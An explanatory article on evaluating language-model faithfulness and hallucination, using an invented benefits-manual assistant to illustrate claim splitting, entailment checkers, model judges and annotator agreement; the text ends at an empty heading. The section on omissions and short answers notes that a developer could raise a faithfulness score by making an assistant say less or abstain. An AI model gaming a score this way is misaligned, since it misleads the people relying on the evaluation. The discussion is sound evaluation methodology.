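# Faithfulness evaluations, needle-in-a-haystack tests and hallucination detection for language models

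## What the three kinds of test measure

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as many assistants that answer questions about a company's own documents. Their answers read smoothly whether they are right or wrong. A model may produce a claim that the document it was given does not support, miss a fact deep in a long text, or make up a fact. Developers test for these failures with faithfulness evaluations, needle-in-a-haystack tests and hallucination detectors. A system can do well on any one of these tests and still regularly give people wrong answers, so a good score on one does not show that the system avoids the other failures.

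### How a model answers, with and without documents

A model processes text as tokens, each of which can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training.

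Without documents, a model can draw only on its parameters. Researchers call a set of factual questions asked this way a closed-book test. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks of relying on memory: the knowledge stops where training stopped, it may be incomplete or wrong, and it never included private material such as a client's files. If the model doesn't know a date, the same procedure that produces correct dates will produce a plausible wrong one, unless the model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know.

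The obvious remedy is to give the model the relevant document along with the question. How much fits depends on the context window, which is all the text a model can draw on while it writes a response, including the response itself. Instructions, earlier turns and attached documents take up room. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, recent Claude models such as Fable 5.2 have a window of one million tokens and some older ones have 200,000. The system rejects longer inputs. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, so the model may read a document poorly even if it fits.

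Many systems therefore send the model only a few passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and stores the lists in an index. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and puts them in the context window with the question. The model then writes its answer from both. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained their system with the five or ten closest passages for each question. Other systems match words instead of meanings, or combine the two.

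*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) points out that the search step decides which parts of the collection the model sees. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, however. On a set of real search-engine questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of those for which none of the fetched passages contained the answer. A RAG answer can thus mix information from the documents with information from training, and the wording does not show which is which. Tang and colleagues note that when an answer is wrong, a score for the final answer alone cannot show whether the search failed to fetch the evidence or the model received it and ignored it.

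### The benefits assistant

The worked examples use an invented company whose assistant answers staff questions from a 400-page benefits manual. The manual is about 250,000 tokens long, or roughly 187,500 words at OpenAI's rate. Its pages are dense, since Anthropic's rule of thumb equates 200,000 tokens with 500 pages or more. The whole manual fits into a window of one million tokens but not one of 200,000, so the company can either supply all of it with every question or use RAG. The manual would divide into about 1,875 passages of 100 words each, so a search that retrieved ten would give the model about 0.5% of the text.

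The assistant gives 2,000 answers a day. Each contains about five claims, meaning statements that a reader can check separately. That makes about 10,000 claims a day, far more than the benefits office could check by hand.

### Support and truth

Faithfulness is whether the source, meaning the text that the answer should be based on, supports what the answer states. Factuality is whether the statement is true. An answer can be faithful to a source that is wrong, or it can state something true that the source doesn't support. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024) found in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* that researchers often conflate the two.

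Suppose the manual correctly gives a 90-day wait for dental cover. It also lists the insurer's phone line as closing at 5 p.m., but the insurer has since extended its hours to 8 p.m. The manual has nothing about braces for adults, and the plan does not pay for them.

| Claim in the assistant's answer | Does the manual support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Dental cover starts after 90 days. | Yes | Yes |
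| The insurer's phone line closes at 5 p.m. | Yes | No, the hours have changed |
| The insurer's phone line closes at 8 p.m. | No, the manual has 5 p.m. | Yes |
| The dental plan pays for adult braces. | No, the manual does not mention them | No |

The 5 p.m. answer is faithful to the manual, which is out of date. The 8 p.m. answer is correct, perhaps because the insurer's website was in the training data, but an employee who checked the manual would find 5 p.m. Qi and colleagues give a similar example, a news article that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that copies the misprint is faithful to the article but false, and correcting the title would make the summary unfaithful.

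Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported claim counts as a fault. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argued that a summary may include background knowledge if the result is accurate. But when they had people check one-sentence machine-written summaries of 500 BBC articles, more than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported material, and over 90% of what the systems had added from outside the article was wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, and the rates will not hold for current models. Another reason to be strict with a benefits assistant, whatever the error rate, is that staff cannot tell accurate additions from inaccurate ones without doing the research themselves.

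Two of the claims in the table lack support. The manual contradicts the 8 p.m. claim, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about braces. Fact-checking datasets commonly label these cases separately. FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia on which Lewis and colleagues tested their system, has one label for claims that the evidence supports, one for claims that it refutes and one for cases without enough information. Anyone with the manual can confirm a contradiction, but a claim that the manual doesn't settle may be harmless or even correct, and checking it requires other evidence. A claim that contradicts the source may still be true, as the phone line shows.

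The distinction between these two cases is more dependable than its technical names, which papers define differently. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" if it cannot be verified from the source. A summary that dates the first Ebola vaccine approval to 2021, when the article gives 2019, is intrinsic. A sentence about Chinese vaccine trials that the article never mentions is extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues had instead separated hallucinations that misuse material from the source from those that add outside material. They classed "former London mayoral candidate" as intrinsic because it garbled the article's own terms, although the article neither confirmed nor ruled it out. In *HalluLens* (2025), a more recent benchmark, "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the model's training data.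 The phrases "contradicts the source" and "left open by the source" are longer but avoid this ambiguity.

### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has drifted in the same way. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, through summarization, where it meant anything the document did not support, to its present loose sense of any fluent but false statement. In their example, a model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is factually correct, but it is a hallucination when judged against the passage.

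Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators should always specify which reference defines truth and how to resolve conflicts between references. For the phone line, the company has to decide whether the manual or the insurer's actual hours take precedence, and the 8 p.m. answer is a hallucination only if the manual does. Even with the same reference, two teams could report different rates for identical answers because they define hallucination differently. Liu and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated when the reference makes it false, and label a claim that nobody can evaluate "unknown", whereas Maynez and colleagues had earlier counted any unsupported span. With the manual as the only reference, the claim about braces is therefore a hallucination under the earlier definition but "unknown" under Liu and colleagues' definition.

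A workable definition of hallucination has to cover any statement presented as fact that is false or that the source does not support. Anyone who reports a hallucination rate needs to specify whether it counts false statements or unsupported ones.

### Three questions, and what each test misses

A faithfulness evaluation tests whether the source supports the answer. The evaluator collects answers and their source texts, checks each claim against the source, and reports the share of claims that are supported. The 5 p.m. answer passes because it matches the manual, even though the manual is wrong. Fixing that error requires correcting the manual, since the assistant already read it accurately. "Faithfulness" can also refer to whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer, which researchers test with very different methods.

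A needle-in-a-haystack test measures whether a model can find a fact in a long text. Chroma, a company that makes search databases, describes the classic version as one in which the tester places a random fact (the needle) in the middle of a long context (the haystack) and asks the model about it. Testers usually vary the haystack's length and the needle's depth, which is its position as a percentage of the text. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) used Balzac's novels as the haystack and invented facts about fictional characters as the needles, so that a model could not answer from memory.

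The text in a needle-in-a-haystack test always contains the planted fact, so the test doesn't show what a model does when the text has no answer. An assistant could find every planted fact in the manual and still tell an employee that the plan covers braces when the manual doesn't say so. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili measured fabrication separately and found that Gemini-2.5-flash, a Google model from 2025, retrieved 98.4% of the planted facts but scored 86.5% on faithfulness, where 100% would have meant no fabrications.

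A detector measures something narrower: how likely it is that a particular answer, or part of one, is hallucinated. There is usually no correct answer to compare it with. One kind of detector is a faithfulness check run on a single live answer. Another kind looks for instability. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question several times, grouped the replies by meaning, and treated wide disagreement as a warning. For example, when asked which protein a cancer drug targets, one model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. The method catches such arbitrary errors, but the paper makes clear that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

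If most dental plans in the training data had a 30-day wait, the assistant might answer "30 days" every time, whatever wait the manual gives. The detector would not flag this error because the repeated answers agree. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness by separating errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. They scored detectors by how often they ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. On science questions answered by a small Llama model, the method of Farquhar and colleagues scored 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones. The other three types of detector also did worse on repeated errors, but by less. A faithfulness evaluation would catch the 30-day answer if its test set included the question.

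### Two places to use the results

Test results inform two kinds of decision. A release gate is a pass-or-fail rule that a team applies to test results before putting a new version of a system into use. A live check is a rule that software applies to each answer while the system is in use, and it determines whether the software shows the answer, changes it, withholds it or refers it to a person. For live checks, Farquhar and colleagues suggested that a system could refuse questions likely to produce arbitrary answers, warn the user, or run a further search. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, recommends their method as a safety gate, one of several layers of protection.

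Both gates in the benefits example judge whole answers. An answer is unfaithful if it makes at least one claim that the source does not support. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, consider whole-answer labels suitable for comparing models and filtering output, though these labels do not show where in the answer the error is. The company's release gate uses a test set of 400 questions, and 16 of the current version's answers (4%) are unfaithful. In live use the rate is 3%, because staff mostly ask easier questions than those in the test set. That 3% is the base rate, the share of all answers that actually contain a hallucination, here meaning a claim that the manual does not support.

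If 3% of answers are unfaithful, a system that gives 2,000 answers a day produces 60 unfaithful ones daily. A version that passes the release gate will still produce them, and the test results can't be used to identify them. Only a live check can pick them out from the 1,940 faithful answers.

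## Scoring an answer claim by claim against its source

To count the 16 unfaithful answers among the 400 in the benefits company's test set, an evaluator has to compare every answer with the manual. A single mark for a whole answer is too coarse, because answers are often only partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that sentences written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Evaluators therefore split each answer into claims, check each one and combine the results.

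### The procedure on one answer

Suppose a new employee asks when dental cover starts, what it pays for and how late the insurer answers the phone. The search step fetches three passages from the manual:

> Dental cover begins 90 days after an employee's first day of work. The dental plan pays 80% of the cost of fillings and 50% of the cost of crowns, up to $1,500 per person in a calendar year. The insurer's phone line is open on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.

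The assistant replies: "Good question! Your dental cover starts 90 days after your first day. It pays 80% of the cost of fillings and 50% of the cost of crowns. It also pays for adult braces. The insurer's phone line closes at 8 p.m."

The evaluator first splits the reply into claims, usually by prompting a language model. *CREDENCE* (2026) prompts the model to write one claim per line, separate joined statements, and keep every name and number. The sentence about fillings and crowns becomes two claims.

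Each claim then has to make sense on its own. For example, "It also pays for adult braces" becomes "The dental plan pays for adult braces." The annotators in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) replaced pronouns using only the preceding text, so that no claim would include information from later sentences.

Next, the evaluator drops anything that can't be checked, which in this answer is "Good question!" *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built from reviews of scientific papers, filters out rhetorical questions, speculation, commentary and duplicate claims. The speculation rule needs care in a benefits office because it would also remove "the plan may pay for braces", which an employee could well act on.

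The evaluator then finds the passages relevant to each claim. The evaluator can check the claim against only the three fetched passages, to test whether the model kept to what it received, or against all 400 pages, to test whether any part of the manual supports it. Both checks give the same verdicts for this reply because no page of the manual mentions adult braces.

| Claim | What the manual has | Verdict |
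|---|---|---|
| Dental cover starts 90 days after the employee's first day. | The same | Supported |
| The dental plan pays 80% of the cost of fillings. | The same | Supported |
| The dental plan pays 50% of the cost of crowns. | The same | Supported |
| The dental plan pays for adult braces. | Nothing | Not enough information |
| The insurer's phone line closes at 8 p.m. | 5 p.m. | Contradicted |

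The last step combines the verdicts. The most common formula comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems:

F = |V| / |S|

Here |S| is the number of claims in the answer and |V| is the number that the source supports. The reply scores 3/5, or 0.6.

The formula treats contradicted and undecided claims alike, so the separate counts are worth reporting too. Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026), in *Faithful or Findable?*, had a model rewrite descriptions of public datasets and checked the results against the originals. The originals supported 52.8% of the claims and contradicted 5.2%. Another 33.4% lacked enough evidence, and the rest had partial support. The rewrites added unsupported material more often than they contradicted the originals, which a single score of 0.53 would not show.

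### Where the method came from

Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a human-written reference answer. Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* that these measures do not test whether the evidence supports the answer. "Closes at 8 p.m." and "closes at 5 p.m." differ by one character, so the wrong time would score almost as well as the right one.

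Researchers then tried using questions to check answers. Software turns part of the answer into a question ("When does the phone line close?"), answers it from the source and compares the result with the original answer. This fails when a question has several right answers. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, give the example of the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." A question about her profession could also be answered correctly with "comedian" or "writer". Min and colleagues also tried a question-based version but got better results by checking facts directly, because they could not control which questions the model wrote.

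Researchers also applied entailment models to source documents and their summaries. These models are classifiers that take two texts and predict whether the first supports, contradicts or leaves open the second.

Min and colleagues combined splitting and checking for long answers. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people, and paid freelancers to split the biographies into short facts and look each one up in Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts from ChatGPT and 42.5% of those from the older InstructGPT. The human work cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version that searches Wikipedia and prompts a language model for each verdict. The search brought the automatic scores much closer to the human ones. With ChatGPT as the checker, InstructGPT scored 82.1% without any passages and 47.6% with them, compared with 42.5% from the human checkers.

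Their definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions reasonably well. A benefits manual fits them less well, because a yearly limit matters more than a phone number and an amended page may conflict with an older one.

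### Entailment models and model judges

The main alternative to an entailment model for the verdict step is a model judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Es and colleagues give the judge the fetched passages and the list of claims, and ask for a short explanation and a yes or no for each claim.

Entailment models cost far less. *MiniCheck* (2024) compares the two kinds of checker on about 13,000 human-labelled claims. Checking them all cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with a small model of 770 million parameters. At those rates, checking the assistant's 10,000 claims a day would cost about $82 with GPT-4 and $0.18 with the small model. Prices have changed since 2024, but a large model still needs much more computation per claim.

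Small entailment models accept only short texts, so the evaluator has to split the source into passages, score the claim against each and keep the highest score. Judges can take longer inputs, and one with a window of one million tokens could take the entire manual. But doing so once for each of the 2,000 daily answers would use 500 million tokens a day, and the judge might still miss the relevant line.

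Entailment models and model judges also tend to make different mistakes. According to *MiniCheck*, earlier entailment models often missed one bad fact in a claim that contained several, and struggled when the evidence was spread across sentences. For example, in one summary of a radio interview, airlines blame weather and labor problems for delays "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview rejects the labor excuse but accepts the weather one, so the summary is partly wrong. Model judges have tended to accept unsupported facts, and this accounted for most of ChatGPT's errors in the tests by Min and colleagues. The choice of judge also affects the score, although Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, found that it did not change how their main systems ranked.

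*MiniCheck* trains a small checker on examples that target the weaknesses of earlier entailment models. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined, and then a document containing all of those sentences. It then wrote a version without one of the sentences, which no longer supported the claim. Training on such pairs forces a model to check every fact and to combine sentences. A second batch was made by removing one sentence at a time from real documents. The two batches total 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 more from an existing entailment dataset.

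The resulting checker reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for the best earlier small model. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%. These results are for models from early 2024 on difficult claims, but checking errors can matter even at lower rates. The company's 400 test answers contain 2,000 claims, 16 of them unsupported. A checker that wrongly rejected 5% of the supported claims would raise about 99 false alarms.

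Another limit of this small checker is that it outputs only "supported" or "unsupported", so the claims about adult braces and the 8 p.m. closing time would get the same label. It also does not indicate which part of a claim failed, and its developers trained it only on English.

Evidence is mixed on how much the splitting itself helps. In *MiniCheck*, splitting sentences before checking them raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered the small checker's by 1.4. It also made checking two to four times as expensive. In *PROBE*, Zhang, Belcak and colleagues (2026) report that every model they tested did considerably better when it worked in several steps than when it judged an output in one go. The results may differ because *MiniCheck* mostly tested single sentences and supplied the documents, whereas the steps in *PROBE* include finding the evidence.

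*PROBE* has 12,000 test cases from summarization, question answering and style transfer. It scores models separately on splitting text into claims, finding evidence, evaluating the evidence and locating the hallucination. Zhang and colleagues found that models struggled most with finding evidence, and that further training on examples of that step improved it substantially. So when the source is a 400-page manual, a wrong verdict may well mean that the checker never found the right passage. The company should store the passage behind each verdict so that a reviewer can tell a failed search from a bad judgment.

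### From claims to answers

The manual supports all but 16 of the assistant's 2,000 claims, or 99.2%. The same test can also be described as "4% of answers are unfaithful", which sounds worse. If errors are independent, the chance that all five claims in an answer are supported is 0.992⁵, or 0.961. About 3.9% of answers, or 16 in 400, would then contain at least one unsupported claim.

Errors are often not independent, since a model that misreads a passage may make several false claims from it. If the 16 unsupported claims were all in four answers, only 1% of answers would be unfaithful. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. At the same claim-level rate, and assuming independence, about 18% of answers with 25 claims each would contain one. That length is about the average in the experiments of Bouchard and colleagues.

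Grading by claim and grading by sentence can give very different scores. When Bouchard and colleagues graded biographies written by Gemini-2.5-Flash, 72.3% of the claims were correct, but only 46.2% of the sentences were. They left subjective claims out of the first figure, which may account for some of the difference. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless its unit is clear.

The share of correct claims can be averaged in two ways. Min and colleagues score each answer and then average the scores, while Terrenzi and Ayvaz pool the claims from all the texts. If one answer has a single claim, which is wrong, and another has nine claims, all correct, the first method gives 50% and the second gives 90%.

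For a release gate, the company counts answers with at least one unsupported claim. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure and reports 18.6% for a standard RAG system and 7.1% for its own. The measure suits a benefits office because an employee who pays for braces on the basis of one wrong claim isn't helped by the three correct claims in the same reply. The average is more useful to developers checking whether a change made the assistant somewhat better or worse.

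### When splitting changes the result

The score also depends on how the splitter divides the same reply into claims. If it leaves fillings and crowns together, the dental reply has four claims and scores 2/4, or 0.50. If it separates them and adds the trivial claim that the insurer has a phone line, the score rises to 4/6, or 0.67. The reply counts as unfaithful either way. Two teams' average scores are comparable only if both teams split answers with the same model and prompt.

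Splitting an answer into claims can also change its meaning. "Part-time staff can join the plan if they work at least 20 hours a week" may become "Part-time staff can join the plan", which is false for anyone who works less. If dental and vision cover together cost $40 a month, an instruction to separate joined statements can lead to two false claims, that dental cover costs $40 and that vision cover costs $40. The rules in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) address this by requiring each claim to be indivisible, make sense without its context and keep its conditions.

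*Drift Inspector* (2026) gives one measure of how often current splitters fail. Three people judged 136 claims that a model had extracted from abstracts of research papers. A good claim had to be self-contained, faithful to the abstract, limited to one point and about the paper's contribution. The three rated between 90.5% and 97.8% of the claims as good. A majority also caught all 44 bad claims that the researchers had planted, so they were not simply approving everything. But people do not always agree on what a good split is. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), three specialists judged splits on criteria such as clarity and completeness, and all three agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the criterion.

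The first version of an evaluator will probably need correction. The evaluator in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* grades systems that search the web and write reports. When people audited its work, including how it split up the text and the verdicts it gave, they found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed. After corrections, the share fell to about 46% in the second round and about 4% in the third.

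### Inference, conflicting passages and citations

Suppose the assistant tells someone who starts work on March 1 that dental cover begins on May 30. The manual doesn't contain that date, but it follows from the 90-day wait. A checker that looks for matching text would count the date as invented. Es and colleagues call an answer faithful if its claims "can be inferred from the context", so this answer would count as faithful.

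Claims that are neither arithmetic nor guesswork are harder to score. If the manual covers braces for children, a model might infer that it covers them for adults. Terrenzi and Ayvaz record a reason for every claim that lacks full support, and they separate unsupported inference from invented detail, the two most frequent reasons in their study. The company could write a rule that calculations from figures in the manual count as support, but extending a benefit to another group does not.

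A source can also contradict itself. Nie and colleagues describe a search that returns a 2015 guideline recommending 50 mg of a drug and a 2026 guideline recommending 100 mg. Under the rule in *MiniCheck*, a claim is supported if any one document supports it, so an answer of 50 mg would pass because the 2015 guideline supports it. To catch this, the evaluator has to look for passages that contradict a claim even after finding one that supports it. Someone also has to decide which passage to follow. Nie and colleagues warn against simply choosing the newest, because an attacker can plant a fake update. A company that controls its own manual has less of that risk and could follow the latest amendment.

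Citations can't replace checking each claim, because a citation shows only that the system attached a reference. In 2023, Min and colleagues examined PerplexityAI, a search-based assistant, and found citations on 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a reader couldn't use the presence of a citation to judge whether a sentence was supported.

Testing a citation means checking the claim against the cited passage alone. If the assistant cites the page on fillings for a sentence about fillings and braces, the page supports only half of the sentence. The annotators in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* therefore assigned citations to individual facts instead of giving each fact all of its sentence's citations. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) has one score that compares each claim with the sources cited for it and another, its version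 of the Ragas score, that compares the claim with everything the search fetched. If a claim fails the first test but passes the second, the assistant had the right evidence but cited the wrong page.

### Omissions and short answers

The dental reply leaves out the $1,500 yearly limit, and none of its five verdicts reflects this. An employee planning several crowns would need that figure more than the phone line's hours. The formula counts only the claims in an answer, so the omission does not lower the score. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England. Nearly all its facts are supported, but it stops after she loses her place in the succession and never explains how she regained it and became queen.

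This scoring benefits short answers most. If the assistant had replied only that dental cover starts after 90 days, it would have scored 1/1. An abstention contains no claims, so its score would be zero divided by zero, and Min and colleagues exclude abstentions from their average. A developer could therefore raise the score by making the assistant say less. For example, Bouchard and colleagues raised the share of correct claims in Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies from 72% to about 90% by dropping the half of the claims with the lowest confidence scores. Readers might prefer the shorter biographies, but the score does not account for the information removed.

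Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. In their comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography, compared with 37 for ChatGPT, and abstained less often. Readers can use these figures to tell whether an assistant has become terse or evasive, but not whether it left out something important.

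To find missing claims, the evaluator needs a list of what a good answer should contain. Ros and colleagues had experts write the correct answers to 200 questions about telecom documents. Their "factual correctness" score divides the number of correct claims by that number plus half the total of wrong and missing claims. The most faithful of their five models scored 0.859 on faithfulness but 0.303 on factual correctness. Much of the gap probably came from the search step. It put the right passage among its top three results for only 28.5% of the questions, so the model could stay close to its passages and still not have the answer.

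For the dental question, the list would have five entries: the 90-day wait, the two percentages, the yearly limit and the 5 p.m. closing time. The one-line reply about the wait contains one of them and misses four, so its score drops from 1.0 to 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. Someone in the benefits office would have to write a list for each of the 400 test questions and revise the lists whenever the manual changes.

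## Labelling answers by hand and checking a model judge against the labels

A model judge can score all 400 of the company's test answers in minutes. To know how far to trust the scores, the company needs to compare some of them with labels that people assign by hand. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, found that model judges commonly agree with people better than other automatic measures do, but they still treat human labelling as the standard, although it is slow, expensive and partly subjective.

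### Writing the labelling rules

Annotators can pass or fail a whole answer, label each claim, or mark the exact words that lack support. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the last method in *RAGTruth*. They gave six models from 2023 the same 2,965 tasks. Each task was to answer an everyday question from three passages, summarize a news article, or turn a business record into a short description. Annotators marked every unsupported stretch of text in the 17,790 answers and found at least one in 43.1%.

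In one example, the source recommended 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy but gave 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures. The answer gave 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. A reviewer who saw only "fail" next to that answer could easily miss the problem. Marked words are also easy to convert into a verdict on the whole answer. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which tests a detector on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, counts an answer as hallucinated if any of its words are marked. For the benefits assistant, labelling claims is a reasonable compromise, because the company can compare each label with the judge's verdict on the same claim.

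The labelling rules also need categories of error. RAGTruth's annotators recorded whether the marked words conflicted with the source or added something baseless, and whether the problem was evident or subtle. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) categorizes errors by how much they matter to the reader. Its 660 summaries come from ten models, which each summarized the same 66 short passages. A hallucination is "unwanted" if it contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither supported nor true. It is "benign" if the passage doesn't support it but common knowledge or simple reasoning does, as when a summary of a passage about the price of Tesla's Model S adds that Tesla makes the car. "Questionable" covers cases on which reasonable people differ, such as rounding a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to almost 3 hours.

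These choices have a large effect on the results. When Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had them in 49% of its summaries and ranked fourth of the ten models. When they counted all three categories, its rate rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh. (The rates are high because the collection consists mostly of difficult cases.)

Labellers therefore need an explicit rule for background knowledge. If the assistant adds that fillings repair tooth decay, the addition is harmless, but the manual doesn't say it. Niu and colleagues labelled such additions as hallucinations because models often get details wrong and their knowledge goes out of date. They also flagged additions that might be true, so that anyone applying a more lenient standard could leave them out. The company could do the same and report the hallucination rate with and without the flagged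 additions.

Missing information in the source causes a similar problem. Some business records in RAGTruth had empty fields, which some models treated as "no". Niu and colleagues counted these answers as hallucinations and flagged them separately. By that rule, "The plan does not pay for adult braces" is unsupported because the manual never mentions adult braces, even though the statement is true.

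Annotators will still disagree, so the rules should include a way to settle disputes. In RAGTruth, two people labelled each answer independently, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. FaithBench had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection. At least two labelled each summary alone and then discussed their differences, but they could keep their original labels if they were confident in them. Agreement before the discussion was sometimes no better than chance, partly because even specialists overlooked errors.

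Bao and colleagues also ran a trial on 30 summaries before the main work. They found that annotators didn't know the vocabulary of European sports and that some passages contradicted themselves, so the team removed the affected samples. In a trial on 30 benefits answers, the company might find that annotators disagree about what "dependent" means or don't know which amendment takes precedence. Staff will ask those questions, so the company can't drop them and should instead add a ruling for each to the instructions.

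### How far people agree

Suppose two people in the benefits office each label the same 200 answers. The company picked hard answers, ones that two automatic checkers had disagreed about.

| | Second annotator passes | Second annotator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator passes | 160 | 12 | 172 |
| First annotator fails | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

They agree on 176 answers, or 88%. But each of them passes 86% of the answers, so they would often agree even if they assigned their labels at random. By chance alone, both would pass 0.86 × 0.86 = 74.0% of the answers and both would fail 0.14 × 0.14 = 2.0%, for a total of 75.9% after rounding. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the most by which it could:

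κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759) ≈ 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the annotators had each marked half of the answers as failing, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. The two annotators in RAGTruth agreed on 91.8% of answers. If each flagged about 43% of the answers, as in the final labels, their kappa would be about 0.83. They agreed on only 78.8% of the marked spans, since it is harder to agree on exactly which words are at fault than on whether an answer has a fault at all.

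Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.75 for summaries that were either fully consistent or unwanted, and 0.58 when they added the benign and questionable cases.

Disagreement between annotators limits how precisely we can interpret any automatic score. The two annotators agreed that 16 of the 200 answers were unfaithful and disagreed on another 24. The share of unfaithful answers is therefore 8% if the company requires both annotators to fail an answer, or 20% if one is enough. Whether a judge that reports 12% is right also depends on how the company settles disputes.

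The labels also limit how accurate a judge can appear. A judge's sensitivity is the share of unfaithful answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of faithful answers it passes. Suppose a judge copied the first annotator's verdicts exactly and the company tested it against the second's. Its sensitivity would be 16/28, or 57%, and its specificity 160/172, or 93%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, would be only 75%, even though it performed as well as a trained person. Labels that the annotators have discussed and agreed on are a better standard, but small differences between judges (or between detectors) may still come from the labels.

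### Setting up a model judge

The judge's prompt should contain the annotators' rules, including the rulings on calculations, background knowledge and silence. Specific questions make it easier to trace a disagreement to a particular rule. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, has an average of 39 criteria per task, drafted and reviewed by experts with help from a language model. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and a short justification for each criterion.

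A model judge generates each token from the text before it, so its rationale can influence the verdict only if the rationale comes first. Evidence on how much this order helps is limited. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared several prompts on four labelled collections of summaries. GPT-4o reached an average balanced accuracy of 77.4% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and 76.6% with one that asked for structured output. A mid-sized Qwen model gained eight points from the reasoning prompt, but a Llama model of similar size lost one. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the company should try both orders on its own labelled answers.

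A vote among several judges should reduce the influence of any one judge's biases, but Tamber and colleagues found that it did not always improve accuracy. On FaithBench, a vote among four models scored 80.2%, while the best of the four scored 84.0% alone. Voting did help on some of their other data, but they kept a single judge to save computation. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) warns against treating agreement between models as independent confirmation, because their errors are correlated.

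Whatever the design, the company should test the judge on a large enough set of labelled answers that it did not use to write the prompt. The judge in *CompareDR* (2026), which compares pairs of research reports, agreed with 69 of 80 human preferences, or 86%. With only 80 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 92%.

### A judge that learns from labelled answers

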